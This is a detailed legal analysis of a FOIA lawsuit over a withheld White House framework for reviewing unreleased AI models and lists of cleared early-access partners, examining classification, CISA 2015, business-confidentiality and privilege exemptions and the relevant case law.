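The framework is dated Friday, July 31, one day before the deadline in the executive order. This supports the official who told Axios the following Monday that the framework "was complete by the deadline". Outsiders had some reason to doubt that, since the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) wrote in September that the benchmark for covered models, due on August 1, had "appeared to slip". The index doesn't show whether the benchmark was late, because the order treats the classified benchmark and the framework separately.

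The framework is only seven pages long, or about a page for each subject the order calls for. These are terms on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property, a way to decide which models are covered, and a process for choosing partners. The text could still set clear rules at that length, but it probably leaves many details to officials or to separate agreements with each company.

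Axios reported on September 9 that the framework has no process for companies to report publicly when an unreleased advanced model causes a real-world incident. The gap had become more noticeable after a breach at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

The same article reported that officials had shared a draft with companies and received edits, but that participants were later "essentially relying on memory". If so, even companies that follow the framework may not have a copy of the final text. A developer that disagreed with officials about what it had accepted would then have trouble proving its case.

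The companies' edits could help show whether the largest developers wrote rules to suit themselves. The index lists no drafts or edits, but the agencies may still have them, because Protect Democracy's narrowed request covers only the version that officials had reportedly completed by August 1. The index also wouldn't show any later changes to the framework.

### A draft order instead of a legal opinion

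The government offered one record to cover the legal authority for both the framework and GOLD EAGLE, a draft executive order from May 24. The draft includes a discussion of legal authorities between ONCD and the Office of Legal Counsel, the Justice Department office that advises the executive branch on the law.

The draft dates from a hurried rewrite, three days after Trump rejected an earlier version on May 21. Matt O'Brien of the Associated Press reported that Trump signed the final order less than two weeks after postponing the ceremony.

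The May 24 draft is a poor guide to the legal basis of the two programs because it is more than two months older than the framework and seven weeks older than the announcement of GOLD EAGLE. The lawyers could have discussed whether the president may create such programs, but they could not have checked the final terms of either. It is also unclear whether the draft still contained the mandatory 90-day review that Trump had rejected. If it did, the lawyers might have been discussing powers that the signed order does not claim.

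The index lists no final legal opinion. On its case page, Protect Democracy argues that the administration set up the process "without any legislation or legal authority of any kind", and the missing opinion gives that claim a little support. It is far from proof, because there are several places where an opinion could be:

- The Office of Legal Counsel may have one. The Justice Department is not a defendant, so the agencies' search would not necessarily have reached that office's files.
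- The president's own lawyers may have one. They work in the White House Office, which FOIA does not cover.

Officials may also have decided that a voluntary program didn't need a separate legal opinion, and relied on the signed order and their agencies' existing powers. It is still surprising that four agencies working on two new programs identified only one record about their legal authority, and that record was a draft.

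### Partners cleared before the rules were ready

The other 28 records are 27 emails and one Commerce Department letter, all sent to AI labs. They identify trusted partners that the government had cleared to use a covered model before its release. The government says it withheld the records because the partners' names come from confidential customer lists that companies submitted to ONCD.

The first message dates from June 25, 36 days before the framework's date. Press reports had already described trusted partners in June, and the index now confirms from the government's own files that officials were clearing them before the framework was final.

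It is harder to tell which models the messages concern. June 25 was the day before OpenAI began its limited preview of GPT-5.6, and Anthropic's Mythos 5 was under export controls at the time. Forlini (2026) reported in Fortune that Google said on July 21 it had given the government access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release. Any of these developers could have received some of the messages. The government wrote the index in October, so it may also have applied the term "covered model" to models that officials reviewed before they set the threshold.

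The messages bear on whether officials approved the participants in OpenAI's preview or just received a list of them. The index describes messages from the government to the labs about partners it had "cleared". Together with the explanation about customer lists, this suggests that a lab proposed its customers and officials told it which ones could have access, which is more consistent with the accounts of government vetting. But the index doesn't tie any message to GPT-5.6, and the vetting would have been a formality if officials approved every name they received.

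The last message is dated September 17, almost seven weeks after the framework, so officials kept clearing partners after they had finished the rules. ONCD also seems to have played an important part in choosing partners, since the companies sent it their customer lists.

We can infer little about the number of partners from the number of messages, because one email could name a hundred companies and the next could add just one to the same list. The records average less than two pages each, so many probably consist of a short note and some names.

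The messages are incomplete evidence about favoritism because the index includes only those sent to the labs. Suppose Alder, the imaginary developer, sent ONCD a list of 120 customers and officials cleared 100. The reply would name the 100, but a reader would also need Alder's original list to identify the 20 that officials turned down.

### No terms for GOLD EAGLE

The index lists no terms of participation for GOLD EAGLE, although Protect Democracy still asked for them after narrowing its request. An agency that withholds a record normally has to list it, so the most likely explanation is that the search found none.

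Signed agreements with companies may not exist. According to Faegre Drinker, the administration had "substantially scaled back" the program by mid-August, leaving it mainly to sort reports for VINCE, the existing platform for reporting flaws. A company that uses VINCE might not need to sign anything new.

The terms could also be in records the agencies didn't search. Neither the government's cybersecurity agency nor Carnegie Mellon University, which runs VINCE, is a defendant. The narrowed request might also have missed a standard agreement for banks and utilities, because it covered only records that officials had given to AI companies.

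The Treasury is a defendant, however, and the order put it in charge of forming the clearinghouse. If AI companies had accepted written terms, the Treasury would probably have a copy. Protect Democracy could argue in court that the search was inadequate, and the agencies would then have to explain where they looked and what search terms they used. The group could also send a new request to the Department of Homeland Security, which includes the cybersecurity agency.

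### The case in December 2026

As of early December, there were no published reports of a ruling on the exemptions, a briefing schedule or any other step after the October letter. Press accounts do not name the judge. The court may still have acted, since reporters seldom cover scheduling orders in FOIA cases.

If Protect Democracy contests the exemptions, the next major step will probably be summary judgment, in which a judge decides the case on written evidence without a trial. The government would usually file first, with sworn statements from officials explaining why each exemption applies. Protect Democracy would then respond and could ask the judge to read the records in private. Reading them all would take too long in many FOIA cases, but these records total only 60 pages.

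## Withholding on grounds of national security and cybersecurity law

The government claims Exemptions 1 and 3 for every record except the draft executive order. It needs only one valid exemption to withhold a passage, so Protect Democracy has to defeat every exemption claimed for that passage. Exemption 1 is usually hard to challenge because judges seldom second-guess officials about national security, but the officials' own conduct in this case gives a judge reasons to doubt the claim. The Exemption 3 claim relies on the disclosure ban in CISA 2015, but the ban's wording fits these records poorly.

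### What makes a record classified

Exemption 1 covers information that an executive order allows officials to keep secret for national defense or foreign policy, if they have properly classified it under that order. The current order is Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009 (Obama White House, *21st Century Government*). The director of the Information Security Oversight Office, which supervises classification across the government, confirmed in August that this order defines the rules (ISOO's *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026)). The D.C. Circuit (2025), the federal appeals court in Washington, held that agencies can withhold information that meets the order's criteria and that officials have properly classified.

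Under the order, an official can make a new decision to classify information only if:

- the official has the authority to do so, which belongs to the president, the vice president, agency heads and others whom the president designates, and officials who receive it from them in writing;
- the government owns, produced or controls the information;
- the information falls into one of eight categories, such as intelligence methods, technological matters relating to national security, or the vulnerabilities of infrastructure;
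- the official decides that disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security, and can identify or describe the damage.

Congress created ONCD in 2021, so its director's authority to classify would have to come from a later designation. The government may not need one, because people who copy or summarize already classified information can mark the copy or summary as classified without any special authority. Most classification is of this kind, known as derivative classification. In 2017, the last year with published figures, officials made 58,501 original decisions and 49 million derivative ones, Lauren Harper wrote in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start*.

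The framework could contain classified information of this kind. For example, any passage that repeated the secret threshold for covered models would be classified.

That would justify blacking out the passage, but not necessarily withholding seven pages. Executive Order 13526 requires officials to mark which portions of a document are classified, and to put a small amount of classified material in a separate addendum whenever practicable. Protect Democracy said in its complaint that it did not want the classified tests or thresholds, so the government could remove them without withholding anything the group had asked for.

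The group also wrote that it "does not seek classified information." The government could use that sentence to argue that a properly classified framework falls outside the request. But the group wrote it believing that the framework was unclassified, so a judge would probably not treat it as giving up the request for the main document in the case.

### What "grave damage" means

Executive Order 13526 has three levels of classification, which depend on how much damage officials expect from disclosure.

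| Level | Expected damage to national security |
|---|---|
| Confidential | "damage" |
| Secret | "serious damage" |
| Top Secret | "exceptionally grave damage" |

In the October letter, as Bot Mutiny quotes it, ONCD wrote that disclosure could cause "grave damage". That phrase doesn't match the standard for any of the three classification levels. The closest is Top Secret, which requires "exceptionally grave damage", and the difference may just be careless drafting. The government doesn't have to prove grave damage to win, because information classified at the lowest level also qualifies for Exemption 1.

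The phrase could still hurt the government's credibility. Officials normally keep Top Secret information on secure networks and show it only to people with the right clearance. But 27 of the 28 messages about trusted partners were emails to AI labs. If officials used ordinary email, they either broke the rules or didn't consider the names Top Secret at the time.

A classified document should show its classification level, who classified it, the reason, and when the classification ends. A missing date or reason doesn't by itself make the document unclassified, but the government would have to explain the omission. No published account of the October letter gives these details for any of the records.

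### Classifying a record after a request

A White House official implied that the framework was unclassified on August 3. If so, someone classified it later, possibly because Protect Democracy requested it on August 7.

Executive Order 13526 allows officials to classify information after someone has requested it, provided the government has not properly released it to the public. They must decide document by document, and the agency's head, deputy head, or senior official responsible for classification must take part personally or direct the work. A single decision to classify everything Protect Democracy had requested would violate the order. Reviewing the records individually would not take long, however, because the framework and the messages total 53 pages.

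If officials skipped these steps, a judge might let them correct the mistake rather than order immediate release, because disclosure could still be dangerous.

The government could say that it had no reason to classify the framework while it controlled who saw the text, and that it reconsidered when a requester wanted to publish it. That explanation is reasonable for an ordinary internal document but less convincing for one whose release could cause grave damage, because one would expect officials to classify such a document before discussing it with private companies.

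### Whether the official's remark binds the government

An agency can't use Exemption 1 to withhold information that it has already officially made public. Lawyers call this the official acknowledgment doctrine. The leading case is *Fitzgibbon v. CIA* (1990), in which a historian wanted CIA records about the disappearance of a critic of the Dominican dictator Rafael Trujillo. The appeals court in Washington set three conditions:

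1. The information already public must be as specific as the information requested.
2. The two must match.
3. The information must have become public through an official and documented disclosure.

The August remark doesn't meet these requirements because the official spoke anonymously and revealed none of the framework's contents. Later press reports about its terms don't help either, because under Executive Order 13526 an unauthorized disclosure does not automatically declassify information.

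Courts apply the doctrine strictly. In *National Security Archive v. CIA* (2024), a research group wanted a 1989 report about Able Archer 83, a NATO exercise that had alarmed the Soviet Union. The State Department had already published the report in an official history, but the appeals court held that another agency's disclosure did not bind the CIA. The CIA won under both Exemptions 1 and 3, according to ASAP's *Case Law Developments* (2025). ONCD could likewise argue that it isn't bound by what an unnamed person elsewhere in the White House told a reporter.

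The remark is more useful to Protect Democracy as evidence of when officials classified the framework. An anonymous quotation in a news article is weak evidence in court, but the government could easily disprove it with a copy marked as classified on July 31, the framework's date. If it can't produce one, the official was probably right.

Showing the framework to companies doesn't make it public. Officials can share classified information with company employees who have clearances, have signed a nondisclosure agreement and need to know it. Axios reported that companies were relying on memory for the final terms, which suggests that officials may have tightly controlled the text. But if people without clearances edited a draft or attended the detailed briefings, the government would have to explain why it trusted them with such dangerous information.

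### The security argument for the two kinds of record

The government's best argument for withholding the framework is that publishing it could reveal how officials protect unreleased models. A foreign spy could use a description of where the models are stored, who can log in, or what the logs record. Details of the testing could also help a developer hide a dangerous ability from the reviewers.

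Those dangers don't apply to everything such a framework should contain. A spy would learn little from a page about how developers apply or how officials choose trusted partners, and that page would be the most useful for judging whether the process is fair.

The argument for withholding the partners' names is simpler. Organizations with early access to a powerful hacking model are valuable targets, and a full list would help attackers identify them. The government doesn't have to show that each name is sensitive, because Executive Order 13526 allows officials to classify a collection of unclassified facts if together they reveal an additional connection that meets the usual standard for classification.

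This argument weakens once a model is public. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on July 9, so a hacker would gain little from learning which companies had been cleared to use it in June. The government could reply that the same companies will probably get the next model early. But it would then be withholding the names based on a prediction about future access, and it would need to explain why disclosing the older names is still dangerous. A company may also be free to announce its own access, unless it has promised not to.

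### The ban on hiding wrongdoing or restraining competition

Executive Order 13526 forbids officials to classify information in order to "conceal violations of law, inefficiency, or administrative error", prevent embarrassment, restrain competition, or delay the release of information that needs no protection. These bans are directly relevant to the suspicion of corruption, but whether officials violated them depends on their intent.

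Suppose officials cleared Birch, the imaginary security company, as a favor to its owner and rejected its competitor Cedar. They would violate the order if they classified the list to hide the favor. But if their reason was that hackers might attack Birch, the secrecy could be lawful even though it also hid the favor and helped Birch compete with Cedar. In practice, judges are reluctant to infer a bad motive when an agency gives a believable security reason.

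Protect Democracy has no direct evidence that officials classified anything for a forbidden purpose. It could point to the late classification, if there was one, and to the August remark, in which the official defended keeping the terms private without giving a security reason. These points would support asking the judge to read the records, but are unlikely to win the case without more evidence.

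### How closely judges examine a classification

The agency has the burden of proof, but judges give substantial weight to an official's sworn statement if it describes the harm from disclosure in reasonable detail and no other evidence contradicts it or suggests bad faith. The explanation has to be logical or plausible, but a judge can accept it without agreeing with it.

Courts defer to the executive branch on national security information partly because of the president's constitutional role. The Department of Justice guide to Exemption 1 cites *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), in which the Supreme Court emphasized the president's responsibility for such information as commander in chief. Judges also can't take back a secret they wrongly release, and they may not know what a foreign government could learn by combining it with other information.

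FOIA lets judges read classified records in private and decide whether officials classified them properly. Congress added this power in 1974, over President Ford's veto, after the Supreme Court held in *EPA v. Mink* (1973) that judges couldn't review the decision to classify a record.

Critics think judges and Congress still defer too much to the executive branch. Harper argues that leaving the rules almost entirely to executive orders produces too many secrets. She wants Congress to require a strict definition of "damage to the national security", and notes that the State Department sometimes approves a document for release but the CIA insists that it stay secret. Such disagreements between experts weaken the argument that judges should simply trust them, though they don't show that judges would do better.

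Judges usually read the agency's sworn explanation before deciding whether to inspect the records themselves. They are more likely to inspect them when the explanation is vague, the parties disagree about what the records contain, or the records are short. All three could apply here. The framework is only seven pages long, so a judge could easily check the statement that no part of it can be released.

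A judge's inspection of the records doesn't necessarily help the requester. In 2014, Judge Jackson refused to order fast release in the surveillance case *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. Department of Justice*. She later read the disputed records in private and concluded that the government had properly claimed both Exemption 1 and Exemption 3.

Judges can also review exemption claims sentence by sentence. In a dispute with the military's Special Operations Command, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia considered the exemptions claimed for two sentences on page seven of a report. The command had first claimed only Exemption 5 and later added Exemption 1. ONCD may likewise refine its reasons when it has to defend them in court.

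Protect Democracy's best chance under Exemption 1 is therefore to get part of the framework. If the government can show that a properly authorized official classified it and explain the danger of releasing it, the group will probably not get the whole text. But a judge could well doubt that every one of the seven pages is dangerous to release. The names from the summer may be harder to obtain, because the risk to the partners is easier to explain.

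### The disclosure ban in CISA 2015

A law qualifies under Exemption 3 only if it leaves the agency no discretion over withholding, sets particular criteria for withholding, or refers to particular types of information. The Department of Justice says a law passed after the OPEN FOIA Act of 2009 must also cite Exemption 3 specifically. The records must also fall within the law's scope, according to FOIA Wiki's *Exemption 3*.

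CISA 2015 easily passes the first part of the test. Its provision in Title 6 of the U.S. Code makes any "cyber threat indicator or defensive measure shared with the Federal Government" under the act "exempt from disclosure" under FOIA, and requires agencies to withhold it from the public "without discretion". The provision cites Exemption 3 by its section number.

Courts may have had few chances to apply CISA 2015. The Department of Justice's *Statutes Found to Qualify Under Exemption 3 of the FOIA* (2026) lists laws that courts have accepted, and includes none from Title 6, where CISA 2015 is codified. The list leaves out laws that no court has considered, so the omission doesn't suggest that CISA 2015 fails the test.

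Exemption 3 helps the government because agencies don't have to show that release would do harm. If CISA 2015 covers a piece of information, Congress has already decided that agencies must withhold it. The dispute is therefore about whether the act covers the framework and the partners' names.

### Whether the framework is threat data

The U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2024) limits a cyber threat indicator to information "necessary to describe or identify" aspects of a threat, such as a software flaw, a method of breaking through a security control, or the harm an attack caused. It defines a defensive measure as a device, procedure, technique or other measure applied to a computer system or the information on it to detect, prevent or reduce a known or suspected threat or flaw.

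A report that a bank's login software accepts blank passwords would be an indicator, and a filter that blocks attempts to exploit that flaw would be a defensive measure. A policy about how the government reviews AI models is neither, even if it exists because of cyber threats.

The government's best reply is that the framework contains security procedures for the place where officials keep a model, and some of those could count as defensive measures. But the ban covers measures "shared with" the federal government, and officials wrote the framework themselves.

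In another part of the law, Congress protected indicators and measures "shared by or with" state and local governments. The federal clause leaves out "by or", which suggests that it doesn't cover what federal officials write and send to companies.

The final text may include information a company supplied in its comments on the draft, such as a technique it uses to stop intruders. The government could withhold that passage if the company shared it under CISA 2015, but the passage wouldn't justify withholding a page about choosing partners.

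CISA 2015 also required the attorney general and the homeland security secretary to make their final policies for handling threat data "publicly available" within 180 days. That duty doesn't apply to the review framework, which is a different policy, but the law plainly treats data from companies differently from the government's own rules. The Exemption 3 claim for the whole framework is therefore very weak.

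### Whether a list of customers is threat data

The claim for withholding the partners' names is somewhat stronger because the government says the names came from companies' customer lists. It matters little that the government sent the 28 records to the labs, rather than receiving them, if the records repeat information that the law protects.

A customer's name still isn't normally necessary to describe a threat. Suppose Alder's list includes only the name "Birch". That shows Birch might use a model, but it doesn't describe a flaw or an attack. If it also includes a note that Birch needs the model to confirm a flaw in its login software, the description of the flaw could qualify, and the government could black it out. The government would still need another reason to withhold the name.

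The definition also includes "any other attribute of a cybersecurity threat", and the government could argue that the identity of a likely target is such an attribute. That reading would cover almost any organization, because almost any could be a target.

Protect Democracy could also argue that the companies didn't send their lists through the system CISA 2015 created. The law made the Department of Homeland Security the main recipient of electronic threat reports, and its list of seven "appropriate Federal entities", reproduced by CustomsMobile, doesn't include ONCD. This argument is less persuasive than the one about the definitions, because the law anticipates that companies will share some data by other routes, and its disclosure ban refers to the federal government as a whole.

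Calling the lists threat data could also create a legal problem for the government. CISA 2015 lets agencies use such data only for specified purposes, mainly cybersecurity, and generally bars them from using it to regulate a company's lawful activities. Officials used the lists to decide who could have a new model. They could argue that this was a cybersecurity purpose and that companies took part voluntarily, but critics who consider the framework a licensing system would call it regulation.

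A court may never settle these questions. In 2025, an official upheld the government's refusal to release 19 pages about a federal search for intruders at VR Systems, a Florida elections company. The cybersecurity agency had claimed Exemptions 3, 4 and 7, but the official relied on Exemption 4 and saw no need to consider the others, according to the U.S. Coast Guard's *DHS FOIA Appeal Number 2024-HQAP-00428* (2025). A judge could likewise uphold the withholding of the partners' names under Exemption 4 alone, since the government also calls the names confidential business information.

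### What happens if CISA 2015 expires

If CISA 2015 expired on December 11, that would not help Protect Democracy get these records. The law's expiry clause, in the U.S. Code's *Effective period*, keeps its provisions in effect for information that the government obtained under the law before it lapsed. The law firm A&O Shearman interprets the clause the same way in *Cybersecurity sunset*, its guide to an earlier expiry date.

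The last message in the index is from September 17, when the law was in force. If the names in these messages qualify for protection, they will keep it even if the law lapses. But the government would need another exemption to withhold customer lists that companies send after a lapse.

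## Withholding on grounds of business confidentiality and privilege

Even if a judge rejected the claims about national security and cybersecurity law, the government could still try to withhold all 30 records under two other exemptions. It claims Exemption 4, which covers confidential business information, for the 28 messages that identify trusted partners, and Exemption 5, which covers privileged internal material, for the framework and the draft executive order. The partners' names and the draft order fit these exemptions fairly well. The framework fits less well because it appears to be a finished policy, and officials discussed it with companies.

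### What makes business information confidential

Besides trade secrets, Exemption 4 covers privileged or confidential "commercial or financial information obtained from a person", and a company counts as a person. To withhold the partners' names, the government therefore has to prove that the information is commercial, came from outside the government, and is confidential.

The current definition of "confidential" comes from a dispute over food stamp sales data. A South Dakota newspaper asked the Agriculture Department how much each store had taken in through the program. The department released the stores' names and addresses but withheld the sales figures. The lower courts ordered it to release those too, because disclosure would not cause the stores "substantial competitive harm". Justice Gorsuch, writing for the Supreme Court in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019),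 rejected that test because the statute doesn't mention competitive harm. The Court held that commercial information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. It left open whether the assurance is necessary.

The ruling made it easier for agencies to use Exemption 4. The newspaper had also argued that judges should read FOIA's exemptions narrowly, but the Court said the exemptions deserve a "fair reading".

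### Whether a name is commercial information

A case about execution drugs suggests that a company's name alone may not qualify as confidential business information. The Bureau of Prisons refused to identify its suppliers of pentobarbital, which it used in 13 executions in 2020 and 2021, according to Bloomberg Law's *Shielding Lethal Injection Contractors' Identities Not Justified* (2023). A district judge upheld the refusal, but the appeals court in Washington reversed in 2023, with opinions by Judges Pillard and Sentelle. The government had argued that the suppliers historically kept this information private. JURIST's *US federal prison agency loses appeal to withhold names* (2023) reported that this was not enough without evidence that the names concerned "the exchange of goods or services or the making of a profit".

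In *Citizens for Resp. & Ethics in Wash. v. DOJ*, the government got a second chance to justify withholding the names. The district judge granted its renewed motion and part of the requester's in March 2024, according to the Justice Department's summary of the case. ONCD could likewise lose at first and return with better evidence.

The federal appeals court for the western states interpreted "commercial" narrowly in *Center for Investigative Reporting v. United States Department of Labor*. It held that the Labor Department had to release reports on the makeup of contractors' workforces because those reports alone did not reveal production details or profits.

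A customer list is more plainly commercial than a workforce report because it shows who buys from whom, and a competitor could use it to approach the same buyers. A 1965 Senate report on FOIA, which Gorsuch quoted, gave "customer lists" as an example of what Exemption 4 protects. The government will probably win this point for partners that pay for a lab's products. It would have more trouble with a university or public agency that a lab had invited to test a model for free.

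### Whether the names came from the companies

Officials wrote the 28 messages, but a government email can still contain information that a company supplied. Suppose Birch, the imaginary security company, is one of the 100 customers that officials cleared from Alder's list. The government's reply reveals its own decision to clear Birch, but also that Birch is Alder's customer, which Alder told the government.

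Protect Democracy's best argument under Exemption 4 is that an agency cannot "obtain" its own decisions from someone else. The federal appeals court in New York accepted a similar argument in 2010, in Bloomberg's suit against the Federal Reserve for the names of banks that had borrowed from it during the financial crisis. The court held that facts about the Fed's own loans were not information it had obtained from the banks. The decision doesn't bind judges in Washington, but the two cases are closely comparable.

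The government can reply that the two facts about Birch are hard to separate, because a list of partners cleared for Alder's model is also a list of Alder's customers. Protect Democracy could suggest blacking out the labs' names and releasing the partners' names. Readers would then learn that Birch had early access to a model, but not which lab made it. This would work less well when the date reveals the lab, since many readers would connect a message sent on June 25 with OpenAI's preview of GPT-5.6.

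### Whether the companies keep the names private

The government also needs evidence of how the labs treat their lists in practice. If Alder names Birch in its advertising, it can hardly claim that the relationship is secret. Confidentiality could differ from one customer to the next, so a single claim that the lists are confidential might not justify withholding every name.

The labs apparently supplied their lists voluntarily, which helps the government. Under a 1992 decision of the appeals court in Washington, information that a company volunteers is confidential if the company would not customarily release it to the public.

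The government may have a harder time showing an assurance of privacy for the earliest messages. The executive order calls for confidentiality terms, and the framework presumably contains them, but the first message predates the framework by five weeks. The government would have to find an earlier promise to the labs or argue that it didn't need one.

The labs could also defend the secrecy themselves. In the food stamp case, the Agriculture Department chose not to appeal, but a trade association for grocers appealed instead and won. So the dispute might continue even if the White House later decided to release the names.

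The government has the better case for withholding lists that would expose a lab's customers. Its case is weaker for partners whose relationship with a lab is already public, and for any message that shows the government's choice without revealing which lab the partner is a customer of.

### The privileges under Exemption 5

Exemption 5 covers memos and letters within or between agencies that a private party could not normally obtain in a lawsuit against the government. In effect, it lets an agency use the same privileges against a FOIA requester that it could use in other litigation. Bot Mutiny reported that the October letter claims three of them:

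- The deliberative process privilege protects officials' advice and discussions before a decision. The agency must release any facts that it can separate from the advice.
- The attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications in which an agency seeks or receives legal advice.
- The presidential communications privilege protects records that reflect the president's decision-making, including advice that his close White House advisers write or request. It covers whole documents, including the facts in them.

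A good sworn statement can be enough to prove that a privilege applies. *America First Legal Foundation v. USDA* (Judge Garcia, 2025) concerned plans to promote voter registration that 14 agencies had sent to President Biden's White House. A White House lawyer swore that the president's advisers had used the plans in advising him. The appeals court found nothing in the record that contradicted the lawyer and let the agencies withhold the plans.

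Protect Democracy should expect a similar statement about the framework. But the executive order told agencies to build a working review process, and officials then presented one to companies. Protect Democracy can cite both facts as evidence that the framework differs from a plan that agencies send to the president for his consideration.

### Why a finished policy is not a deliberation

The deliberative process privilege lets officials argue freely before they decide, so it doesn't cover the decision itself. In *NLRB v. Sears, Roebuck & Co.* (1975), the Supreme Court held that Exemption 5 protects an agency's discussions while it works out its policy but requires disclosure of its "effective law and policy". Lawyers call this the rule against secret law, and it keeps officials from applying rules that the people affected have no way to read.

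In *United States Fish and Wildlife Service v. Sierra Club, Inc.* (2021), the Supreme Court explained how to tell a draft from a settled policy. An environmental group wanted draft opinions on whether a proposed rule for industrial cooling equipment would endanger protected species. Staff at two wildlife agencies had written the drafts, but their superiors never approved them, and the proposal later changed. The Court let the agencies withhold the drafts. It wrote that a document is final only if the agency treats it as its settled position, even if nothing came after it.

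The framework looks final by that test. An official said it was complete, and the government was still clearing partners seven weeks after the framework's date. Protect Democracy calls it "the rules by which the federal government now governs" in its complaint, though that is the plaintiff's description.

Some evidence suggests that officials still considered the framework unfinished. Forlini (2026), in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reported that companies reviewed the "current draft" on August 4, and Mitchell reported that officials were thinking of adding open models. But agencies can revise any policy, so planning a change doesn't make a policy a draft. If the government argues that the July 31 text was a draft, it will have to explain why it offered that text in response to a request for the completed framework, and say whether a later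 version exists.

The government's better argument is that the framework is voluntary, so no company has to submit a model. In the Sierra Club case, the Court looked for legal rather than practical consequences, and Garcia described secret law as a decision that "binds subordinates or a regulated party". But the framework may well bind the officials who run the review, for example by limiting how long they can keep a model or setting rules for how they choose partners. If it does, it could be secret law even though companies can refuse to take part.

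### The directive that a judge released in 2013

Courts developed the rule against secret law in cases about the deliberative process privilege. In *Center for Effective Government v. U.S. Department of State* (2013), one judge on the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia also applied the rule's reasoning to the presidential communications privilege.

President Obama signed a directive on foreign aid and development in September 2010. The White House published a detailed fact sheet but not the directive. The Center for Effective Government, a nonprofit, requested the text from the State Department and the Agency for International Development, and both refused. In court, the government relied only on the presidential communications privilege.

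Judge Ellen Segal Huvelle read the directive in private and ruled for the nonprofit. She reasoned that the privilege exists so that advisers can speak frankly to the president, and that the directive did not reveal their advice. It had gone to more than 30 senior officials, who could pass it on to staff with a "need to know", a phrase the government never defined. Lower-level employees then used it to carry out policy rather than to advise the president. Huvelle warned that if a document could stay secret merely because it came from the president, a president could govern by secret law.

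Protect Democracy's case is similar because officials are carrying out a policy while withholding its text. Its case is stronger in some ways. The order told agencies to develop the framework, whereas Obama signed the 2010 directive himself. Officials also discussed the framework with companies, while the directive circulated only inside the executive branch.

But the government could distinguish the two cases. The directive had the force of law, while the framework is voluntary. Obama's fact sheet copied parts of the directive word for word, but the current White House has published none of the framework. Huvelle's decision also doesn't bind other judges, and it relied on the idea that judges should read exemptions narrowly, which the Supreme Court rejected in the food stamp case six years later.

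The biggest difference is that the government never claimed the 2010 directive was classified. In *Canning v. United States Department of State*, a 2015 case in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, the State Department argued that a five-page memorandum in which Obama ordered a policy study on the Middle East was both classified and privileged. The court did not need to rule on privilege. If the government can prove that it properly classified the whole framework, Huvelle's reasoning won't help Protect Democracy.

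Huvelle also mentioned a 2013 ruling in which another judge let the NSA withhold a partly classified presidential directive on cybersecurity. That judge held that the directive wasn't an agency record subject to FOIA because the White House controlled it. The same argument would be awkward for ONCD to make, because it is a White House office that answers FOIA requests and has listed the framework among its responses.

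### What follows from showing the text to AI companies

Exemption 5 covers only communications within or between agencies. In 2001, the Supreme Court held that the exemption did not protect letters to the Interior Department from Indian tribes that were pursuing their own claims to water. AI developers also have an interest in how the government reviews their products. If officials gave them the July 31 text, the government would have trouble arguing that it was an internal communication.

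Disclosure to outsiders can also waive a privilege, but the extent of the waiver depends on the privilege. Judge Pillard (2021) explained in *Protect Democracy Project, Inc. v. National Security Agency* that voluntarily showing legal advice to outsiders who don't need it waives the attorney-client privilege, often for related communications too. Under the presidential and deliberative privileges, the government loses protection only for the document or information it released. Officials could therefore still withhold earlier drafts and their own discussions even if companies received the finished framework.

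It is unclear whether the companies read a draft, heard a summary, or looked at the final text without keeping a copy, so the government could argue that it never released the July 31 version. Courts compare documents closely when deciding whether an earlier disclosure waived the right to withhold. In the NSA case, a published report described a phone call that a secret memo also recorded, but the court found no waiver because the memo contained details that the report left out.

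### Why suspected misconduct may not help

The NSA case also limits how much the suspicion of corruption can help Protect Democracy. In March 2017, President Trump called the NSA's director and asked whether he could refute news stories connecting Trump with Russia. The agency's deputy director wrote a memo about the call. Protect Democracy requested the memo and argued that the government should at least release the parts that showed misconduct.

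The appeals court read the memo and ruled against the group. The presidential communications privilege covers an entire document, so no part of the memo had to be released. The court also refused to make an exception for credible allegations of wrongdoing. A prosecutor or a party in another kind of case can sometimes overcome this privilege by showing a need for the evidence, but a FOIA requester cannot.

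Some district judges have recognized a misconduct exception to the deliberative process privilege. Others have held that the exception doesn't apply in FOIA cases, and the appeals court left the question open. If the framework contained evidence of favoritism and the presidential privilege covered it, the government could lawfully withhold that evidence from a requester.

### Why the draft order is easier to withhold

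All three privileges could plausibly cover the May 24 draft of the executive order. Trump signed the final order nine days later, so the draft predates his decision. Officials were changing the terms that spring and cut the planned review period from 90 days to 30, according to Mondaq. The draft also records ONCD's discussion with the Office of Legal Counsel.

Protect Democracy faced a similar obstacle when it sought a memo from the same office about the 2020 airstrike that killed an Iranian general. White House lawyers had requested the advice, and according to the Justice Department's summary of *Protect Democracy Project, Inc. v. DOJ*, the judge wrote that there was "little doubt" the presidential communications privilege covered it. He still postponed his ruling until he had read the memo in private.

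The group's best reply is that the government offered this draft as its record of the legal authority for both programs. Under the *Sears* decision, an agency can lose the protection for internal advice if it expressly adopts the advice as its policy. But listing a document in response to a FOIA request is very different from adopting its reasoning. The draft will probably stay secret unless officials publicly relied on its reasoning elsewhere.

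### Harm from disclosure and the duty to release the rest

Since 2016, an agency that claims an exemption has also had to show that it foresees harm from release, unless another law forbids disclosure. The appeals court in Washington held in 2021 that the agency must explain how releasing the particular kind of record would damage its deliberations, and that a general fear of discouraging frank discussion is not enough.

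The government could defend withholding the draft order by arguing that lawyers might avoid putting doubts in writing if the public could read them within months. That argument applies to the framework only if it records who proposed what. Releasing a page of instructions for developers on how to apply would disclose a rule without disclosing anyone's advice.

Under a 2022 ruling by the appeals court in New York, the relevant harm from releasing the partners' names is harm to the companies' commercial interests. To show such harm, the government could describe how a competitor might use the list to poach Alder's customers. It could also argue that release is already prohibited by the Trade Secrets Act, which makes it a crime for officials to disclose certain business information without authorization. In that case, it wouldn't have to show harm.

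The government must also release whatever it can reasonably separate from the exempt material. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), in which advocates urged Trump to publish the framework, accepted that there might be "legitimate reasons to withhold some portions". A judge could similarly black out security procedures and release the steps for joining the review and the criteria for choosing partners.

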